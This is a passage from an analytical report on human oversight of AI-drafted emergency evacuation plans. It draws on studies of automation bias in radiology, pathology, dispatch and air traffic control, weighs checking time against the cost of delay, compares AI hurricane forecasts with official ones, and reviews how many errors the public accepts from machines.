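The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping rather than bad advice doing harm. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis experiment with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations made diagnoses less accurate than they were without AI.

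*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Dratsch and colleagues found a larger effect when 27 radiologists rated mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
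|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. An emergency manager with 20 years of flood experience could still accept a bad evacuation route.

The effect isn't always this large. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue before and after seeing an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice moved a correct estimate to the wrong side of a 25% threshold. Correct advice fixed a wrong estimate 29 times, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. The 7% includes assessments where the AI was right, so when the advice was wrong, it misled the experts more often than that. Time pressure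 didn't change how often this happened, but it seemed to make their errors larger.

### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

People can also reject correct advice. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues tested a model that listens to emergency calls in Copenhagen and flags likely cardiac arrests (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021). For a random half of the flagged calls, the dispatcher saw an alert and could ignore it or immediately send an ambulance and a doctor. The system hid the alert for the other half.

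Across 1,110 cardiac arrests, the model recognised 85.0% and the dispatchers recognised 77.5%. Yet in the trial, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) with the model's alerts and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without them, a difference that could be due to chance. They were also no faster with alerts.

The model's advantage largely disappeared because the trial's main comparison covered only cardiac arrests that the model had flagged. Dispatchers recognised 90.5% of these without alerts, so the alerts could have added at most 9.5 percentage points, less than the 10-point difference Blomberg and colleagues had planned for. The result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7, so the alerts may still have helped a little.

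The dispatchers also missed 22 arrests with the alert on their screens. They had reason to doubt the alerts, since only 17.8% were correct. But if dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. If the service had ambulances to spare, acting on every alert would have been worthwhile as long as missing an arrest was more than 28 times as bad as a needless response.

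Two practical problems reduced the benefit further. The alert typically appeared only about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest anyway. Server downtime also meant that the model processed only 75% of calls, so a model that recognises 85% of arrests on those calls recognises about 63% of all arrests.

### Choosing between waiting patients in Sweden

Lee, Kim and Chang found only one other randomised trial of AI in emergency dispatch published since the start of 2021 (*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, 2026). Spangler, Morelli and colleagues ran that trial at two Swedish dispatch centres, where several low-priority patients sometimes have to wait for the same ambulance (*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, 2026). In a randomly chosen half of these situations, a tool marked the patient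 at highest risk.

Dispatchers sent the first ambulance to the sickest patient, as judged by later vital signs, 68.3% of the time with the tool and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time. The tool also seemed to speed up the choice, as the median time from entering the patients to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with it and 202 seconds without it.

Dispatchers followed the tool in 80.9% of situations and overrode it about 126 times. If they had always followed it, they would have been right 72.2% of the time and made about 26 more correct choices.

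The tool's benefit is uncertain because Spangler and colleagues stopped the trial before it reached its planned size, and the result is so close to the threshold for statistical significance that a different random seed for filling in missing data could move it across. Lee and colleagues rate the trial as having a high risk of bias and have some concerns about bias in the Danish one. Still, dispatchers in both trials did not make full use of the models' accuracy, so a service could be wrong to assume that human review can only improve on an AI system's advice.

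### Uncertain predictions in the control tower

The controllers described earlier could often tell from the radar display whether a conflict alert mattered, but a controller who receives a prediction may not yet have such evidence. SafeOPS, a European research project, studied this problem using predictions of go-arounds, in which an arriving aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. It may then come too close to an aircraft that has just taken off from the same runway.

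Beller, Özer and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support*, report the accuracy of a model trained on approaches to Munich, where about three in 1,000 ended in a go-around. Five controllers then worked through a simplified simulation with true and false predictions.

| Aircraft's distance from the runway | Go-arounds predicted | Predictions that were right | Controllers' response |
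|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nautical miles | 34% | 88% | No change, because the departing aircraft already had permission to take off |
| 4 nautical miles | 21% | 87% | Held the departing aircraft on the runway and ordered the arriving one to go around |
| 6 nautical miles | 8% | 91% | Kept the runway clear and let the arriving aircraft continue |

True predictions at 4 and 6 nautical miles kept the aircraft further apart and reduced the number of instructions controllers had to give. False predictions didn't bring the aircraft too close together in the simulation, but at 6 nautical miles they wasted a take-off slot, and at 4 they sent away an aircraft that would have landed.

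The controllers didn't catch the false predictions because they couldn't tell them from true ones in time. At 4 nautical miles, a false prediction comes true because the controller orders the go-around. An airport that only checked whether predicted go-arounds happened would count that false prediction as correct. The simulated aircraft stayed safe because the response was safe whether or not the prediction was right.

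CORDIS's *Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows* reports that controllers found it acceptable for the system to miss some go-arounds, as long as the ones it predicted carried 90% confidence. This is reasonable because controllers can still follow their usual procedures when the system misses one. But the 90% figure is their preference and has not been tested as a limit. *SafeOPS Final Project Results Report* (Beller, Abate and colleagues, 2023) leaves the minimum precision to a future study of costs and benefits.

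SafeOPS's *Risk Framework for AI-based predictions* estimates that overconfidence in the predictions is highly unlikely. The simulation didn't test that estimate, because the researchers assumed controllers would be willing to use the predictions and did not study how their trust might change over time.

### Why rarer errors can be harder to catch

A more accurate model can make the person checking its plans worse at catching errors. When 2% of statements are wrong, a checker regularly finds errors and learns what they look like. If only one statement in 1,000 is wrong and errors are independent, about one 60-statement plan in 17 contains an error. A checker who has just read a dozen plans without errors may be tempted to read the next one faster.

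The checker's queries also become less useful when errors are rare, as the flood alarm did in the drier season. If 0.1% of statements are wrong, and a checker questions 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones, fewer than 2% of the queries are about a real error. Colleagues who have to answer them may stop taking them seriously.

A lower catch rate can cancel out the model's improvement. If dangerous errors fall from 5% of plans to 1% while the reviewer's catch rate falls from 90% to 50%, the share of plans that reach crews with a dangerous error stays at 0.5%, so buying the better model has not made the county safer.

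It is less clear how much the rarity of AI errors lowers the catch rate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the displayed AI prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings. The pathologist's answer matched the wrong prediction in 93 of those 120, so pathologists avoided at most 23% of the AI's mistakes. That is a poor catch rate, but the researchers didn't compare it with the rate for a less accurate AI.

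### Checks that share the same blind spots

The lung trial suggests that people also miss AI errors because the cases that mislead the AI are often difficult for them too. In 81 of the 93 wrong answers that matched the AI's, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. The other 12 changed from right to wrong after the pathologist saw the prediction, so automation bias does not explain most of the missed errors. This makes a human check least reliable on the cases the AI gets wrong, where the service most needs it.

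The Danish figures hint at the same problem. In the trial, dispatchers without alerts recognised about 90% of the arrests that the model flagged. If they recognised the same share of all flagged arrests, those would account for nearly all of the 77.5% of arrests that they recognised overall, so they would have recognised hardly any of the arrests that the model missed. This is only a hint, because the trial's analysis left out about 300 flagged arrests.

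Even excellent checkers can miss errors when they rely on the same faulty data as the plan. For example, 40% of the errors in a county's AI-generated plans might come from an outdated flood map that every checker also uses. If each check catches 80% of the other errors and none of those from the map, 52% of the errors remain after one check and about 42% after two. Further checks would never bring the share below 40%. A phone call to someone at the river could find errors that all of the checkers missed.

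A second language model may share the first one's data and its tendency to misread that data, as the correlated forecasting errors described earlier suggest. Asking the same chatbot whether its plan is correct would not count as the independent check that EASA's exception requires.

### Showing sources

An AI system could make checking faster by linking each statement to its source. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how sources affect doctors' decisions. Each of 46 doctors answered 16 questions about skin conditions, then saw an AI answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

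The sources helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. The AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the doctors who served as raters saw support for its answer in at least one source, and on 65.8% of the others. But some sources seemed to support wrong answers. When the AI was wrong and a doctor had started with the right answer, the doctor kept it in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.

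These numbers are small, and because every doctor saw sources, the experiment doesn't show whether sources are better than none. Doctors who were already leaning towards the AI's answer may also have been quicker to see support for it. Still, a link alone is weak protection. If a plan says a school can shelter 400 people and links to the school's fire safety report, the checker has to find the capacity in the report, not just confirm that the report is about the right school.

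Explanations don't reliably help a reviewer catch errors either. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Users also defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, so a long explanation could increase their deference.

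### Forming a judgement first

Checkers could form their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' experiment did this, and they still abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI disagreed and was wrong. The pathology experts who gave their own estimates first also changed some correct ones. Writing down a judgement first therefore doesn't prevent automation bias. These experiments can't show whether it reduces the bias, because neither had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion.

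The stronger argument for using this method on an emergency plan is that it can reveal omissions. A planner who reads the draft first may check every bus on it without noticing that it leaves out the nursing home. Spending five minutes before reading the draft to list who will need help and which roads will flood first gives the planner something to compare it with.

### A second check and planted errors

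A second checker can catch what the first one missed, but this takes another two hours of somebody's time. The second checker shouldn't see the first one's conclusions. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, summarised in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inaccurate advice made readers less accurate whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person. A note that reads "checked, looks fine" could therefore mislead a colleague much as a confident AI system could. The second checker should also use different sources, such as the bus company instead of the county's vehicle list, so that the check adds more than another reading of the same documents.

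Before relying on either check, a county can measure its catch rate by planting known errors in practice plans, much as the researchers in Pakistan did with diagnoses. If staff find 45 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is probably between 78% and 97%. At 78%, about seven times as many errors get through as at 97%, and the error limit changes by the same factor.

The planted errors should resemble real ones, including omissions and outdated facts. They should be rare in at least some drills. If staff know that every practice plan contains five mistakes, they will search harder than they would during normal work. Planted errors might also keep checkers alert, but the trials with doctors measured the effect of wrong advice and didn't test whether practice at spotting it helps. A county should keep planted errors out of plans that crews might use, in case nobody removes them.

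### Marking what matters most

A checker with limited time can do the most good by starting with the few statements that could get somebody killed. In the earlier example with five such statements, each right 90% of the time, all five were right in only 59% of plans. If a checker spends two minutes on each of them and catches and corrects 90% of the errors, that share rises to about 95%. Checking these five takes ten minutes, while checking all 60 statements would take two hours. The checker could spend any time left on the other 55.

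The benefit depends on choosing the right five and on people responding to the marks. In the Swedish trial, a coloured marker showed whether the tool's confidence in its choice was high or low. The tool was accurate 78.5% of the time when confidence was high and 67.4% when it was low, but dispatchers followed it about equally often (81.7% and 80.3%). A label alone may not change what people do. A stronger rule would prevent staff from releasing the plan until someone has recorded how they confirmed each critical item.

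Marks should depend on the consequences of an error rather than the AI system's confidence, because the system can be very confident about an outdated bridge report. The county should decide in advance that bridges, oxygen supplies and evacuation times always need checking. The list should also include groups of people, such as nursing home residents, because a mark can't appear beside a group that the draft leaves out.

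### What people know and the system doesn't

The best argument for human oversight is that people often have information the system lacks. The Swedish dispatchers excluded cases from the trial when a patient's location affected the choice, someone was outdoors and at risk of hypothermia, or healthcare staff were already with a patient. The finding that dispatchers should have followed the tool more often therefore applies only to the remaining cases, after they had removed many in which their own knowledge mattered.

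Letting dispatchers decide the cases where the tool's confidence was low improved accuracy little. Spangler and colleagues calculated what would have happened if dispatchers had followed the tool when its confidence was high and made their own choice when it was low. They would have been right 71.8% of the time, about the same as if they had always followed the tool. Handing uncertain cases to a person helps only if that person has useful information the tool lacks.

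In a flood, that might be a road engineer's knowledge that a gate on the evacuation route is locked at night, or a nurse's knowledge that three residents can't sit upright on a bus. These facts may not be in any database, and a duty officer who reads the finished plan alone won't find the problems they cause. So the people who know such things need to see the relevant part of the plan, and their answers need to reach the system before it writes the next version. Asking the nurse about one page could take five minutes and catch an error that a two-hour check against the county's records would miss.

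## When is an imperfect plan better than a later one or none?

Spending two hours checking an evacuation plan can delay the evacuation by two hours. If a river is rising, some residents may lose their escape route in that time, even if the plan was already correct. A strict reliability requirement can do similar harm on a larger scale by keeping a useful system out of service for years while its developers improve it.

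The best-known version of this argument concerns self-driving cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, estimates that hundreds of thousands of lives could be saved over 30 years if regulators allowed the cars on the roads when they were only slightly better than human drivers, instead of nearly perfect. The cars would start saving lives sooner, and data from the road would help developers improve them faster.

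That conclusion depends on two conditions that an emergency plan may not meet. The system must already be better than what people would otherwise use, and it must improve with use. A county that never records the errors in its AI-generated plans doesn't know whether the first condition holds and can do little to meet the second.

### Adding delay to the comparison

Let *E*(*t*) be the expected harm from errors that remain in a plan after *t* minutes of checking, and *W*(*t*) the expected harm from waiting that long. Then

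total expected loss = *E*(*t*) + *W*(*t*)

As staff check a plan and find errors, the expected harm from errors falls, but the expected harm from delay rises. Staff should keep checking as long as the next few minutes remove more expected harm than the delay adds.

Suppose an AI-generated evacuation plan would lead to 0.8 expected deaths if the county used it unchecked. Staff check the most dangerous items first, and each half-hour of checking halves the remaining harm. In one flood the water is close, and each half-hour of delay adds 0.15 expected deaths. In another the county has two days' warning, and each half-hour of delay adds only 0.01.

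| Time spent checking | Harm from errors | Total loss, water close | Total loss, two days' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 30 minutes | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 60 minutes | 0.20 | **0.50** | 0.22 |
| 90 minutes | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 0.65 | **0.09** |

When floodwater is close, the county does best to act after an hour, with the plan only half checked, but with two days' warning it should finish the check first.

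Using the same figures, we can judge when a later plan is worth waiting for. Suppose a planner could write a plan by hand in four hours, with only 0.05 expected deaths from errors. With the water close, total expected deaths would be 1.25, so even the unchecked AI draft would do less harm. With two days' warning, the handwritten plan's total would be 0.13, far lower than the unchecked draft's but slightly higher than the checked one's.

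Delay rarely adds harm at a steady rate. If the only road out will flood in three hours and driving everyone out takes two, staff can check the plan for an hour with little added harm, but each minute of delay after that leaves more people stranded. If the road might flood half an hour early, they have only 30 minutes to check. Nobody will know these figures exactly during a flood, so before the check begins, the duty officer should set a deadline for releasing the plan. Otherwise, staff can easily keep extending the check a few minutes at a time.

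The county can also release the plan in parts. Residents with cars can leave while staff are still phoning the people on the oxygen list. This works best if the first part is unlikely to change, because a correction may not reach people who are already on the road.

Having no plan isn't always the worst of the three options. Without one, many residents would leave on their own by whichever road seemed safest. A plan that sent them from the hill road to the riverside road would be worse than none.

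### Plans that could never have worked

AI-generated plans should also be compared with the plans people write, some of which are very poor. In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Clarke (1999) examined plans for rebuilding society after a nuclear war, evacuating huge numbers of people after a nuclear meltdown and cleaning up enormous oil spills. Clarke calls these plans "fantasy documents", which had no chance of success but gave organisations and the public a symbol of control. One case is companies' plans for oil spills in Prince William Sound, Alaska, before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there in 1989. Guillén (2001) reviewed the book and found it well researched and balanced.

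Clarke's book shows that official approval is weak evidence that a plan would work. It doesn't establish how many ordinary flood plans are fantasies, because Clarke chose disasters that planners had hardly any experience of, whereas a county that floods every few years can compare its plan with what happened last time. The argument about approval also applies to AI, since a language model could produce a reassuring plan for an impossible task in a few minutes.

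The quality of ordinary plans is hard to measure because most are never used in the disaster they describe. Reviewers can check that a plan covers everything the guidance requires, but a complete plan can still fail. Some evidence comes from people who read many plans. *What's the Future of Hazard Mitigation?* (DeAngelis) is an interview with Chrissy Caggiano of the American Planning Association, who has written and reviewed mitigation plans across the US for 15 years. She finds them stronger and easier to act on when a professional planner leads the work. This is one expert's experience, and it concerns long-term mitigation, not evacuation.

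Many small towns have no such planner, and their emergency staff often mainly do other jobs. Caggiano also says that some states have excelled at mitigation for decades while others are only starting, and that local governments need investment in their capacity before they take over federal responsibilities.

A single error limit can forbid AI-generated plans where they help most. Suppose 20% of AI drafts contain a serious fault. A city with a planning team catches three-quarters of these, so 5% of its final plans are faulty, compared with 8% of the plans it writes by hand. A small town catches only a quarter, so 15% of its final plans are faulty, compared with 40% of its handwritten plans. A 10% limit on faulty final plans would allow the system in the city, where it lowers the fault rate by 3 percentage points, and forbid it in the town, where it lowers the rate by 25. The town's fault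 rate would still be high with the system, and would fall further if the state lent it a reviewer.

### AI hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasting shows what a proper comparison with people looks like. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts each storm's position and wind speed every six hours, for up to five days ahead. After the season it measures how far each forecast was from what the storm did. It also calculates

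skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

where the baseline is a simple statistical model with no information about the current state of the atmosphere. A forecast that is wrong by 60 nautical miles when the baseline is wrong by 200 has a skill of 70%. The baseline allows for the difficulty of the storms, since an easy season lowers both errors.

The NHC first used AI models in its operations in 2025. According to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, the NHC and its partners tested the models thoroughly before forecasters relied on them for any decision. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) then compared the models with the official forecasts for the same storms and times. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives results for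 2026 up to 6 September.

| Season | Storm's track | Storm's strength |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, Atlantic | Google DeepMind's model slightly better than the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead | Official forecast better at 12 and 96 hours, otherwise about equal |
| 2025, eastern Pacific | DeepMind better from 48 to 120 hours | Official forecast among the best at every interval |
| 2026, Atlantic and Pacific | DeepMind's error up to 30% smaller at five days | About equal |

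DeepMind's success in the eastern Pacific is impressive because the official forecasts set accuracy records that year. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that, on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day ones. An extra day of useful warning makes waiting less harmful, because a county can check its plan for longer before it has to act.

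The people who measured the model also helped to build it. Two people who wrote the verification report, and the former NHC official who compiled the 2026 figures, also co-wrote DeepMind's paper. Their involvement matters less than it would for a subjective rating, because the score is a distance between two points on a map.

The NHC uses DeepMind's model even though it is imperfect, but human forecasters still make the official forecast. In 2026 the NHC added the model to some of the blends of models that its forecasters use, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Hogsett says the official forecast is more skilful and consistent than any individual model. The 2025 results don't support the claim about skill if only track accuracy is counted, but they do support the claim about consistency. The official forecasts changed less from one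 update to the next than the main models in the NHC's three-year comparison.

DeepMind's track forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, had the smallest errors overall, but they jumped around before settling on an eastward shift, while the official forecast moved steadily east. Local 10 explains that the National Hurricane Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency because people base evacuations on its forecasts. A county that cancelled and reissued an evacuation order every six hours could do more harm than one that followed a slightly less accurate forecast.

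A month later, conventional models initially predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head for south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. But *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the NHC's blend predicted the storm's strength better. For the same storm, an Alabama emergency manager published an inaccurate graphic from a chatbot. Knowing that both DeepMind's forecast and the graphic came from AI would have done very little to help residents decide which to trust.

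One AI weather model's record is also a poor guide to another's. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has an AI model that predicted storm tracks well in 2025 but predicted strength less accurately than a simple historical average. A correction introduced in August 2026 cut the strength error by two-thirds in tests on the 2025 storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) cites a comparison in which a conventional set of forecasts gave better track probabilities than the AI sets. Nath and Palmer (2026), in *Can AI models reliably forecast extreme weather events?*, call for more rigorous testing before public agencies widely adopt such models.

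Emergency planners can copy the National Hurricane Center's (NHC) approach more easily than they can gather comparable evidence of accuracy. The NHC issued 538 official forecasts for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific in 2025 and could compare all of them with what the storms did. A county may use its evacuation plan only once in ten years, so it has far fewer results to check.

### Is matching human performance enough?

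If an AI system's plans lead to fewer deaths than the plans a county would otherwise use, refusing the system means accepting the extra deaths. This is the main reason, and a strong one, for treating human performance as the standard. People who want a stricter standard usually answer that the same AI error can happen everywhere at once, that it is harder to hold anyone responsible for AI errors, and that the public is less forgiving of them.

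The first objection is about a harm that an average error rate can't show. Suppose the 20 counties in the earlier example share an AI system that halves each county's daily risk of a bad plan, from 1% to 0.5%, but whose plans on any given day are either good for all 20 or bad for all 20. All 20 would have a bad plan on one day in 200. Whether that is better depends on how much worse 20 bad plans are on the same day than on separate days.

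A lower error rate would help, and so would using different systems. The NHC's forecasters value AI models partly because these models make different kinds of error from physics-based ones. Neighbouring counties could get some of the same benefit by keeping their own plans as a fallback.

Responsibility is more complicated. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm, such as a fake kidnapping or a loss of data. They divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI. About 36% gave the AI some of the blame. The researchers then told them that the law can't hold an AI system at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of these cases, depending on the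 method of calculation.

If that happened after a flood, residents could lose compensation, and the company that built the system would have less reason to fix it. The official who approved the plan might also take more of the blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people hold a person more responsible for a bad outcome when that person worked with an AI than when they worked with another human. But the 50 participants in an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) blamed the AI more than its user.

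None of these cases involved an emergency plan, but they give a county good reason to decide who is responsible for errors before it uses one. It could name the official who approves each plan and put the supplier's liability in the contract. A stricter error limit wouldn't remove the need for this, because victims need somebody to answer for an error even if such errors are rare.

### How many errors people accept from machines

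Some studies find that people tolerate fewer errors from machines than from other people. After an AI system misjudged its first patient at a Copenhagen hospital, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues asked radiology department staff what error rates they would accept from people and from AI in diagnosing knee arthritis from X-rays (*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, 2023). The average answers were 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI. Research had found error rates of 10% to 14% for people on a similar task and 13% for this system, so neither would have met a 6.8% limit.

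This was an informal poll of 44 people, after excluding one who would have accepted errors from AI 80% of the time. Including that answer would raise the average for AI to about 8.4%. In interviews for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Swedish women also accepted missed cancers from radiologists much more readily than from AI, because they saw human error as understandable. Two of them worried that an AI system would repeat its mistakes across many patients.

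Larger surveys give less support to a double standard. In *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) surveyed 3,086 people in Germany about predictions such as whether an offender would commit another crime. On average, respondents thought about one in four algorithmic decisions was wrong, and the error rates they would accept were 14 to 21 percentage points lower. But they showed no consistent difference between algorithms and human experts, and wanted far fewer errors from both than they expected.

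In the first survey in *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021), only 11% of Americans said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. At higher levels of safety, people were somewhat less willing to ride with a machine than with an equally safe human driver. Another reason for their strict demands was that they overrated their own driving. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and people who rated themselves highly demanded more from the car. Emergency managers might make the same mistake if they compare an AI system with how good they believe their own plans are, instead of with the plans on file.

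People may care more about whether work is checked than whether a machine did it. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* (Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield, 2026) asked people on the mailing list of a British eye disease charity to rank different ways of assessing eye scans. For the 181 who finished, the error rate and a second check mattered most, and whether a human or an AI read the scan first mattered least. Adding a human checker raised an option's score by about 2.6 points, and adding an AI checker raised it almost as much. Cutting the error rate from 20% to 5% raised it by 1.8. More than half of those who started the survey didn't finish it, so the result may not hold for patients in general.

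Together, these studies give stronger evidence that people want few errors and a visible check than that they want a separate, stricter limit for machines. A preference for fewer errors also doesn't make a strict limit right, because respondents in most of these surveys didn't have to weigh what they would lose by refusing the system.

Public opinion can still change how many people a plan saves. Suppose 1,000 residents must leave, and anyone who stays has a 2% chance of dying. If 900 follow a human-written plan with a 0.1% risk of death, expected deaths are 2.9. An AI-generated plan might halve the risk to people who follow it, but if only 800 do, expected deaths rise to 4.4. The surveys asked about cars, credit scores and medical scans, so they don't show whether residents would ignore an evacuation order because AI had drafted it. If some would, telling them who had checked the plan might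 persuade more of them to leave than telling them how accurate the system was.
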